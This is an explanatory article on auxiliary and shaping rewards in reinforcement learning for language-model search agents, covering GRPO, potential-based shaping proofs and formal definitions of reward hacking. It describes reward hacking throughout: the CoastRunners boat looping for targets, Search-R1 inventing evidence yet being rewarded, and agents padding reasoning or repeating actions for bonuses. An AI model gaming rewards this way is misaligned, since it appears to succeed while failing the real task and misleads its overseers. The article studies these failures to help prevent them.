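# Auxiliary rewards in reinforcement learning: when intermediate rewards keep tracking the final objective and when they are gamed

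## Auxiliary rewards, answer rewards and the true objective

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An auxiliary reward is any reward that designers add to the reward for the final result. Developers first trained large language models this way on human preferences between whole answers, and later, for mathematics and code, on automatic checks of the final result. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, dates a third phase from 2024, when the same methods spread to agents, which work through many steps and use outside tools. More steps mean more behaviour that a designer might want to reward separately, such as searching before answering. Designers hope that rewarding better steps will improve the final result, but this sometimes fails because an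 agent can collect the extra reward while doing the task no better, or worse.

### A search agent and its training

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model first writes out its reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two markers, and the surrounding software runs the query and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues, perhaps searching again, until it writes an answer between another pair of markers or reaches its limit on actions. A question about the birthplace of a film's director might take two searches, one to find the director and one to find the birthplace.

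The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Here it is the language model, which gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer. The reward is the score given to a rollout. Jin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference answer exactly and 0 if it did not, with no reward for the searches along the way.

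A reward of 1 carries little information on a question that the policy always gets right. Training therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, samples several rollouts for the same question and uses the group as the baseline. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, give the formula for rollout i in a group of G:

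Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 1.5 and each of the others has −0.5. The update then makes the tokens in the first rollout more likely and those in the other three less likely.

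### Why designers add rewards

GRPO in this form gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. If the successful rollout above contained two pointless searches and one good one, GRPO reinforces all three equally. Zhang calls this the credit assignment problem and argues that it worsens as rollouts get longer. Agent rollouts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and if a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the rollout fail, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty.

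When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents of three sizes and found that such groups made up between 41 and 48 per cent of the total. In the middle-sized model, 23.5 per cent of groups were entirely right and 14.3 per cent entirely wrong. The entirely wrong groups are the greater loss, because they come from questions the agent has yet to learn. Adding a reward for search quality can make the rollouts' rewards differ again, and in that model it cut the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7 to 23.4 per cent.

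Designers also add auxiliary rewards to discourage behaviors they see in agents trained without them. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists behaviors that appear when agents are rewarded only for the final answer: answering from memory when the question calls for a search, repeating the same query, and issuing malformed or empty queries. Rollouts with these behaviors found less of the relevant evidence and gave fewer correct answers. This doesn't show that the behaviors caused the worse results, since a hard question could lead to both repeated queries and a wrong answer.

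Auxiliary rewards are not always necessary. Jin and colleagues trained models with only the exact-match reward and reported average relative gains of 41 per cent for a larger model and 20 per cent for a smaller one over methods that retrieve documents without this training. Lin and colleagues accept that final-answer signals work for general tasks, but say that they are often too sparse for long searches. The case for adding rewards therefore depends a good deal on how long the rollouts are and how often the agent succeeds by chance.

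### What the added rewards measure

The simplest auxiliary reward checks format. *ReSearch* (2025) pairs an answer reward with a check that the rollout uses the right tags and puts its answer in the required place. This check takes a few lines of code and has almost nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. Length rewards are nearly as mechanical. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit and another whose penalty grows with the overrun.

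Designers of tool-use rewards have to guess what good work looks like, and their guesses differ. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, ReZero rewards each retry, with a discount on later ones, while IKEA gives a correct rollout more reward if it used fewer retrievals. Either choice could suit its own setting, but more searching raises the reward in one system and lowers it in the other, so the number of searches can hardly be what anyone wants for its own sake. Tool-use rewards can also cover the division of labour. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward behind Kimi K2.5, a model that can split a task among sub-agents. One added term rewards real speed-up over working serially, the other rewards sub-agents that finish, and the developers gradually reduce both to zero during training.

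Other rewards credit the agent for finding evidence. *SIGHT* (2026) scores a search agent's final answer by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and so allows partial credit. If the F1 is above zero, the agent receives it as the reward. If it is zero, the agent receives 0.2, provided that the format is valid and the evidence it extracted contains the reference answer. An answer with an F1 of 0.1 therefore receives a smaller reward than a completely wrong answer for which the agent had extracted the right evidence.

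Rewarding reasoning steps for their quality requires some way to judge them. A process reward model is a trained or prompted model that scores intermediate steps, and the scores serve as a process reward. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to get the training labels. Human annotators can grade each step, which is expensive, or software can generate many continuations from a given step and count how often they succeed. They cite work that found the automatic labels were often worse than the human ones.

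Rubric scores replace the single verdict on a step with written criteria. Liu and colleagues use an outside language model to compare pairs of rollouts under such criteria. The most used criterion is how precisely the agent targets the entity and attribute it needs. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses rubrics for whether the reasoning covers the whole question, rests on facts and connects its pieces of evidence. These criteria are much closer than a tag check to what a reader would call good research, but they make the reward depend on a judge that can make mistakes.

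### The answer reward is a proxy too

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The auxiliary reward scores some intermediate behaviour. The answer reward, or outcome reward, scores the final result, and training logs usually show it as "accuracy". The true objective is what the designer wants, and no log contains it. For a search agent, it is probably something like giving a true answer based on evidence the agent found, and admitting when the evidence is missing.

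Whether an answer counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. On the same four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' middle-sized agent averaged 48.9 per cent by exact match, 57.9 by F1 and 61.1 when a language model judged the answers. An exact-match reward would mark some answers wrong even though the judge accepted them.

An agent can also earn the answer reward through faulty steps. *SOAR* (2026) presents a case in which Search-R1 fails to retrieve a key piece of evidence, invents it, and still gives the right answer. The reward is 1, so the update reinforces the invention along with everything else in the rollout. *SOAR* says this happens occasionally but gives no rate. *Chaining the Evidence* raises the related concern that an agent may take a shortcut to the right name by following a few of the clues in a question and ignoring the other constraints.

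The most direct measurements come from *EchoSpec* (2026), which tests how search agents respond to "echoes", passages that repeat a claim. A single echo of a false claim overturned 48 per cent of the answers that Search-R1 had got right, and eight echoes overturned 66 per cent. The agent also searched less, from 2.49 searches per question down to about 1.9, because it stopped once a passage stated an answer. Most of this weakness was there before training, but training made it slightly worse, as Search-R1 deferred four to five points more than the model it started from. On a clean collection of documents, answering from the first passage that states an answer is a good way to earn the answer reward.

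An auxiliary reward can agree with the answer reward while both miss the goal. In *SIGHT*, both rewards compare the agent's text with the same reference string, so an agent that learned to copy the most prominent name from clean search results could raise both scores without checking anything. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that automatic checks are objective but narrow, and that a check on the final answer doesn't prevent a model from guessing or fabricating the steps behind it.

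### Goodhart's law and the boat that didn't finish

A proxy is a measured quantity that stands in for the true objective. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In training, the proxy becomes a target because the optimiser reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that was too rare to matter when the designer chose the measure.

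Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the true objective or that harms it. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimising the proxy lower the expected true reward. Evidence of reward hacking can therefore meet only the first definition, as when an agent pads its reasoning to please a judge without affecting its answers.

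The best-known example predates language-model agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

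DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward, one given for progress towards a goal, and warned that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are potential-based, a form in which the added rewards cancel out over a whole rollout. This fairly describes what the designers intended, but OpenAI mentions no separate reward for finishing. The boat example therefore shows an intermediate reward replacing the final one, and is weaker evidence about agents that receive both, as most search agents with auxiliary rewards do. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about those agents, arguing that each added reward gives the policy something else to exploit, so a single sparse reward is harder to hack.

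### Two ways for rewards to agree

Designers often look for reassurance in the training log, where the average process reward and average answer reward may rise together. Trend agreement means that these two averages move together over training steps. Within-batch agreement means that, among rollouts for the same prompt at the same step, those with better answers also get higher process rewards.

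The average process reward can rise with the average answer reward over training even if the judge scores wrong rollouts above correct ones within each group. Suppose that early in training, one rollout in a group of four is correct, and a judge scores its reasoning 0.2 and that of the three wrong ones 0.4 each. Later, three in four are correct and score 0.6 each, while the wrong one scores 0.8. The average process reward has risen from 0.35 to 0.65 and the average answer reward from 0.25 to 0.75, but wrong rollouts scored higher on reasoning in both groups. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the rise in the average from the advantage but leaves the score difference that favors wrong rollouts.

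Two rewards can also become more correlated when one levels off and the other keeps rising. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained a model to write programs with one reward for running without errors and another for passing every test. After about 100 steps, the first levelled off at 0.92 to 0.96, while the second kept rising from about 0.36 to 0.54. The correlation between the two rewards within groups still increased overall, because a program that passes must also run, so the rewards overlap more as more of the running programs pass. With run success at 0.94, their formula gives a correlation of about 0.19 at the start of that rise and 0.27 at the end.

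Liu and colleagues build within-batch agreement into their method. They accept a draft rubric only if its scores vary within the group and correlate sufficiently with the F1 of the answers, and they drop it later if the correlation weakens. This test doesn't work in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because F1 doesn't vary there, and those are the groups in which the rubric supplies the only signal.

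## When an added reward cannot change the best policy

The correlation test in *ARBOR* needs groups in which some answers are better than others. A much older method needs no such data because it restricts the form of the added reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that an added reward of one particular form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever values the reward takes.

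Their theorem deals with states. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses its next action, and for a language model it is the prompt plus all the text so far. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how close the state is to success. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward for each step the agent waits for it. When γ = 1, there is no discounting and F equals the change in potential. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a rollout, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The theorem states that adding F does not change which policies are optimal.

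### Why the terms cancel

Suppose a rollout passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general result that γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains for a rollout of N steps.

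The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect any choice. The final term can affect choices because the agent's actions influence where the rollout ends. This term disappears if rollouts go on forever, the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, since γᴺ then approaches zero. If rollouts end, the designer has to remove the term by setting the final potential to zero. Once the term is gone, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

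According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975, and Ng and colleagues added a partial converse. For any shaping reward that lacks the potential-based form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy. Such a reward may still be harmless in a given task, but the designer has to show that separately.

Ng and colleagues also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards without this form. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes one from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles to collect reward. Grześ explains the general problem, which is that an agent rewarded for entering an area and not penalized for leaving it can gain more reward by returning repeatedly.

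### Reopening the same document

A search agent can fall into the same loop. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 each time the agent opens a relevant document, and the agent can close and reopen that document without limit. The agent also receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

If the agent opens the document on every second step, its return from the plain bonus is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 50, so an agent that never answers earns far more than the reward for a correct answer.

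For the potential-based version, let Φ be 1 while the document is open and 0 otherwise. Opening it gives a reward of γ × 1 − 0 = γ. Closing it one step later gives γ × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −γ at the start of the loop. The loop therefore returns γ − γ = 0 at any discount factor. If the agent submits its answer with the document still open, the drop from a potential of 1 to a final potential of 0 cancels what it gained.

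With no discounting and a limit of 20 actions, the agent can open the document ten times and still answer on its last action. The returns compare as follows.

| Behaviour | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly without opening the document | 1 | 1 |
| Opens it once, answers correctly | 2 | 1 |
| Opens it ten times, answers correctly | 11 | 1 |
| Opens it ten times, answers wrongly | 10 | 0 |

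The potential-based reward does not discourage the loop. With γ = 1, wasted steps do not lower the return under the original reward, and shaping does not change this. A designer who wants short rollouts has to put that preference into the original reward.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a quick test for shaping rewards. Without discounting, the rewards around any closed loop of states must add up to zero. The plain bonus fails because it adds 1 per loop.

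### Zero at the end, and potentials that change

Grześ shows that shaping can change the best policy when a final state's potential is not zero. In the example, an agent can finish in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second is better. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

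The potential must be zero at the state where a rollout stops, even if it stops because of a step limit. Cancelling the last shaping reward instead does not solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have the same mismatch in their potentials. If the search agent runs out of actions with the document open, the software has to set that state's potential to zero, or the agent keeps the +1. The same state can have its normal potential in a rollout that continues past it.

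Designers may also want to improve the potential during training, for example by retraining the model that supplies it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the calculation uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it, because the terms then cancel as before. Suppose the open document has a potential of 1 when the agent opens it, and an update lowers this to 0.4 before the agent closes it. The closing step must still subtract 1. If it subtracts 0.4, the agent gains 0.6 from opening and closing the document.

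### Milestones, repeated bonuses and habits

Most auxiliary rewards in use are plain bonuses. A one-off milestone bonus, such as +0.2 for opening the first relevant document, gives the agent no reason to keep reopening documents, but it can still change the best policy. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an agent answers a certain kind of question correctly 90 per cent of the time from memory but 80 per cent of the time after opening a document, because some documents mislead it. The bonus raises the expected return for opening a document from 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.9 for answering directly. A milestone bonus can therefore change the best policy if it exceeds the expected loss in answer reward, which may be small. Under potential-based shaping, the agent would receive the same 0.2 on reaching the milestone, but it would be subtracted at the end.

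Repeated bonuses carry a further risk because their total grows with the length of the rollout. If each correctly formatted turn earns 0.01, a rollout of 100 such turns earns as much from formatting as from a correct answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that repeated bonuses can favour longer rollouts or delayed endings, and that one-off bonuses can also change which rollouts the agent prefers.

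Their experiments show why designers use such bonuses anyway. They had a language model write reward functions for small agents solving grid-world puzzles. In one puzzle, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent after the language model revised its rewards using training diagnostics. In a simpler puzzle about avoiding lava, average success fell from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent with rewards written in a single attempt, though results varied widely between runs. None of these rewards was guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

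A third kind of bonus rewards a habit, such as checking an answer before submitting it. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) studies the harness, the software around a language model that decides whether to retrieve information, use a tool, draft, check, revise or submit next. The paper uses an example with a single decision to prove that a bonus for a type of action can change the best policy. Submitting leads to a good result worth 1, and checking leads to a bad result worth 0. If the designer adds a bonus larger than 1 for checking, the best policy is to check, despite the bad result. The example is artificial because checking rarely ruins a task outright, but it shows that such bonuses aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

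Yi and Song trained a harness controller on task results alone, with no reward for checking. On their adapted version of the τ-bench retail customer-service tasks, the controller went from never checking to checking in 17.2 per cent of rollouts, and its score rose by 18.2 percentage points. Forcing a check before every submission raised the score by only 0.1 points. The pattern was similar for database and coding tasks. Checking seems to help at particular moments, so its frequency is a poor measure of good work. The comparison doesn't test a checking bonus directly, and other changes in the controller's behaviour may have contributed to the gain.

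### Potentials scored by language models

The theorem allows any bounded potential, however inaccurate, so it is attractive for scores from a language model. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) had a language model score an agent's progress towards its current subgoal on a scale from 0 to 1 and used this score as the potential. They argue that the best policy stays the same "regardless of how wrong" the scores are.

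Their own numerical check shows that the final state's potential needs more care. The proof assumes rollouts that never end, but the best rollout in the example ends after two steps. With a potential of 1 in every state and γ = 0.9, the best policy's return falls from 0.90 to 0.71. If the final state's potential were zero, the return would fall by the full starting potential, to −0.10. The difference of 0.81 is γ²Φ(s₂), the discounted potential that the final state kept. The best policy remained the best in this example, but the example has only one final state, so it cannot test the case Grześ describes, where a policy chooses between endings.

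The scores in their formula also fail to cancel when the agent moves on to a new subgoal. The formula scores each step's starting and arrival states against the same subgoal. When the subgoal changes, one step adds the arrival state's score for the old subgoal, and the next step subtracts that state's score for the new one. If those scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the agent keeps 0.8 before discounting, which amounts to a milestone bonus. Scoring the arrival state against the new subgoal would restore the cancellation.

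Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, set the potential to zero in all terminal states. They trained simulated robots and learned the potential from a small vision-language model, which chose the image closer to the goal from each pair. When they retrained the potential, they also recalculated the shaping rewards for stored experience, so that both potential values in each reward came from the same version. They say inaccurate comparisons can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. This is the main advantage over using the model's preferences directly as a reward, which makes the errors part of the objective.

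*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to process reward models. It first measures how often these rewards favour the wrong response, using about 84,000 stored responses to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning had a label of 1 for good or −1 for poor, and each final answer was either correct or incorrect. A wrong response with twelve good lines can therefore score 12, while a correct one with five good lines scores 6, including 1 for its answer.

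Under the original rewards, 3.2 per cent of all responses were wrong but had the highest total reward for their question. Another 44.8 per cent were correct but scored lower than the highest total. This second figure overstates the danger because it includes correct responses that were beaten only by other correct responses. DELTA, an earlier correction method, nearly eliminated the second type of error but raised the share of wrong responses with the highest total to 13.5 per cent.

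Forbes and colleagues propose two corrections. One subtracts the response's average process reward from the reward for each line. Scores of 1, 1 and −1 average 1/3, so they become 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3, which add to zero. The agent can no longer increase its total by writing more good lines. The other uses the answer reward. It lowers the process reward of a wrong response where necessary to keep its total below that of the best correct response, and raises the process reward of correct responses that would otherwise fall behind.

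Both corrections reduced both error rates to zero. However, this result follows from the arithmetic, and the test only rescored stored responses. The test shows that the corrections remove the incentive to exploit the process reward, but it does not show whether a model trained with them would learn better than one trained on the answer reward alone.

### A bonus on the finished response

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the theorem's guarantee for a reward that does not meet its conditions. They trained a model to judge the quality of reasoning, using only responses with correct answers, and then used its scores in GRPO training. Let v be the answer reward, either 1 or 0, and let q be the quality score, which they rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The total reward is

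r = v × (0.8 + 0.2q)

A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. Zhang and colleagues describe the quality bonus as potential-based. They define the potential of a partial response as its quality score if the final answer turns out to be correct, and zero otherwise. They take the potential of the bare prompt as zero, sum the shaping terms over the response, and get γᵀ times the quality score of the finished response, where T is its length.

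This is the final term that Grześ requires to be zero, and setting it to zero here would remove the bonus altogether. Without that requirement, potential-based shaping would be no different from an ordinary bonus in this setting, because a language model's state contains its whole text. Any score of a finished response can serve as the potential of the last state, and the sum will equal that score.

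The claim that the set of optimal policies stays the same is therefore false. Suppose two correct responses to a prompt have quality scores of 0.3 and 0.9. Both earn 1 under the answer reward, so a policy that always gives either response is optimal. Under the combined reward they earn 0.86 and 0.98, so always giving the first is no longer optimal. The published proof reaches the wrong conclusion because it subtracts the potential from the value of every state, including the last, whose value must be zero. The proof also omits the condition that the answer be correct, so it applies to a different reward from the one used in training.

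A weaker claim holds for a policy that could put all its probability on any response: its best choice for each prompt would still be a correct response, provided one exists. Real models have limited abilities and may have to give up some accuracy to gain quality. A policy that is right 90 per cent of the time with a quality score of 0.3 receives an average reward of 0.774, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time with a score of 0.9 receives 0.784, so the less accurate policy has the higher combined reward. The gate, the rule that gives the quality bonus only to correct answers, limits this loss of accuracy. Correct answers always receive between 0.8 and 1, so the policy with the highest combined reward must keep more than 80 per cent of the best achievable accuracy.

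The bonus was useful even though the theorem does not cover it. Compared with training on the answer reward alone, it raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 44.0 to 46.0 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 20.4 to 24.2 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues wanted training to favour better reasoning among correct answers, and a reward that left the set of optimal policies unchanged could not have done this.

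### What the guarantee leaves out

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem describes the best policy and provides little information about how training reaches it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several algorithms, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how much reward each action will bring. Good estimates save time, but bad ones lead the agent to explore unhelpful actions first. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this equivalence does not hold when the potential changes during training, so shaping can then alter exploration in ways that no initial estimates would reproduce. Whether the potential is fixed or changing, a run that stops before reaching the best policy may end with a worse one than it would have reached without shaping.

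Müller and Kudenko kept their potential below 0.9, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, because the robot has to give up its accumulated potential when it finishes. With a larger potential, the robot could have lost more reward on the final step than it gained. The theorem would still have held, but the robot might have taken much longer to learn to finish.

Shaping with a final potential of zero has no effect on the update in the form of GRPO described earlier, which uses only the total reward for each rollout. The shaping reward adds −Φ(s₀) to that total, which is the same for every rollout from a given prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes it. A group of entirely wrong answers therefore still provides no training signal. The average-subtracting correction from Forbes and colleagues also has no effect, because its total is always zero. Both methods can still help an algorithm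 that calculates a separate advantage for each step.

An auxiliary reward changes this form of GRPO only if its total differs between rollouts, and the theorem does not cover such rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also enlarge a small difference between those totals, so a designer cannot judge the auxiliary reward's influence from its size alone.

The theorem preserves the best policy under the answer reward as written, even if that reward is flawed. The agents in *EchoSpec* tended to accept the first passage that stated an answer. If that policy earns the most answer reward on the training documents, it remains the best policy under any potential that meets the conditions, even one that gives high scores to careful checking.

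## Why a correlated proxy can help at first and harm later

Most auxiliary rewards are not potential-based, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not cover them. A designer can still ask whether raising such a reward could ever make the true result worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) answers a strict version of this question by comparing how two rewards rank policies.

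### Rewards that never disagree

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In that case, moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The summary by Wang and colleagues given earlier requires the true reward to actually fall, but the formal definition requires only that a fall be possible, even if training never finds the bad policy.

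Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, these rewards are unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much to the owner.

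Even the better proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward but 0 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one gives all policies the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it preserves the whole ranking.

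The proof is short if the agent can pick one of two policies at random at the start and keep to it. Two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst policy, and the agent can mix these two in any proportion. Some other policy might earn as much true reward as a mixture with a 40 per cent chance of the best policy, but as much proxy reward as one with a 60 per cent chance. A mixture with a 50 per cent chance of the best policy would then earn more true reward and less proxy reward than this policy, so the rewards would be hackable. They can be unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

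Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not rule out hacking. Both sets still allow small changes to every action probability, and the theorem applies to any set with that much freedom. A finite set of policies, however, can have an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. If the designer gradually changes the true reward until two policies swap places in the ranking, they must first tie. With finitely many policies, there can be a tie before any pair has swapped, and the reward at that point is such a proxy. With a continuous range of policies, even a slight change in the ranking reverses some pair of close neighbours.

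*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the finite result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which are how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies always lie on one line, and any proxy must then rank the two policies as the true reward does, tie them or reverse their order.

A language model's action probabilities vary continuously, so the result for finite sets of policies gives little reassurance. The result for all policies does not strictly apply either, because a network with limited parameters cannot represent every policy. Even for a finite set, Skalse and colleagues proved only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's reward may not be one.

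### How a rise turns into a fall

Knowing that a proxy is hackable isn't enough to predict when the harm would appear. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the timing with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected return.

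Each policy is therefore a point, and the possible points fill a bounded region with flat sides and deterministic policies at its corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far the policy lies in that direction. The angle θ between the true reward and the proxy, computed after removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect, measures how much they differ. When θ is 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

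Suppose training starts inside the region and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it moves straight along the proxy's direction, and the true reward changes at a rate proportional to cos θ. That rate is positive for any angle below 90°, so even a proxy 80° from the true reward gives an early improvement. When training reaches the boundary, it has to turn and follow one of the sides. The new direction still raises the proxy, but if it is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward falls.

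A search agent with a fixed budget shows how a proxy can help at first and harm later. Suppose the agent has 12 units to spend, and each search uses 2 while each check of a claim uses 1. Each search adds 1 to the true quality of the answer, as does each check, up to four checks. The proxy counts only searches, so the angle between it and the true reward is 45°.

| Stage | Checks | Searches | Proxy | True quality |
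|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Budget fully used | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Highest proxy | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

While the agent has spare budget, more searches improve the answer. Once the budget is used up, each extra search replaces two checks and lowers the true quality by 1. The proxy is defined the same way throughout, and raising it does harm only when the agent has to give something up to do so.

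Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated tasks with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. As they increased the pressure to optimise the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. Falls were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled tasks and proxies, so it can't be used as an estimate for language models.

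### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops at the first policy πᵢ for which the next step satisfies

(J₂(πᵢ₊₁) − J₂(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R₂‖

Here η is a policy's occupancy measure, and ‖R₂‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, this gain equals ‖R₂‖ cos φ. The angle between the path and the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward could therefore fall if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ.

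In the search example, the gain per unit of distance is 1 until the budget runs out. After that, an extra search replaces two checks and moves the policy a distance of √5, so the gain per unit of distance drops to about 0.45. This is below the threshold of 0.71 for a 45° limit, so training stops when the budget is fully used and the true quality is 8.

The rule guarantees that the true reward does not fall before training stops, if the angle is no larger than θ. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy on the path. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward.

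However, the rule lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops when any reward within the angle limit might fall, even though most would still be rising. For a language model, the designer would also have to estimate the occupancy measure from rollouts, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

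### Three possible outputs

Performance on the final objective can also fall because training finds a rare output that the proxy overrates. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) constructed an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
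| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score gives 60 per cent weight to true quality and 40 per cent to a spurious feature. The third output scores highest on the spurious feature. Training multiplies each starting probability by exp(β × proxy score), where β sets the strength of optimisation, and rescales the results to add to 1. This reweighting exactly maximises the expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

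At β = 30, for example, the third output's weight is 0.02 × e^19.2 and the first's is 0.49 × e^18.6. Their ratio is 0.02/0.49 × e^0.6, or about 0.074, up from 0.041 at the start. The second output has almost no probability left because its proxy score is much lower. The expected values are as follows.

| β | Probability of first / second / third output | Expected proxy | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
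| 0 | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 0.92 / 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
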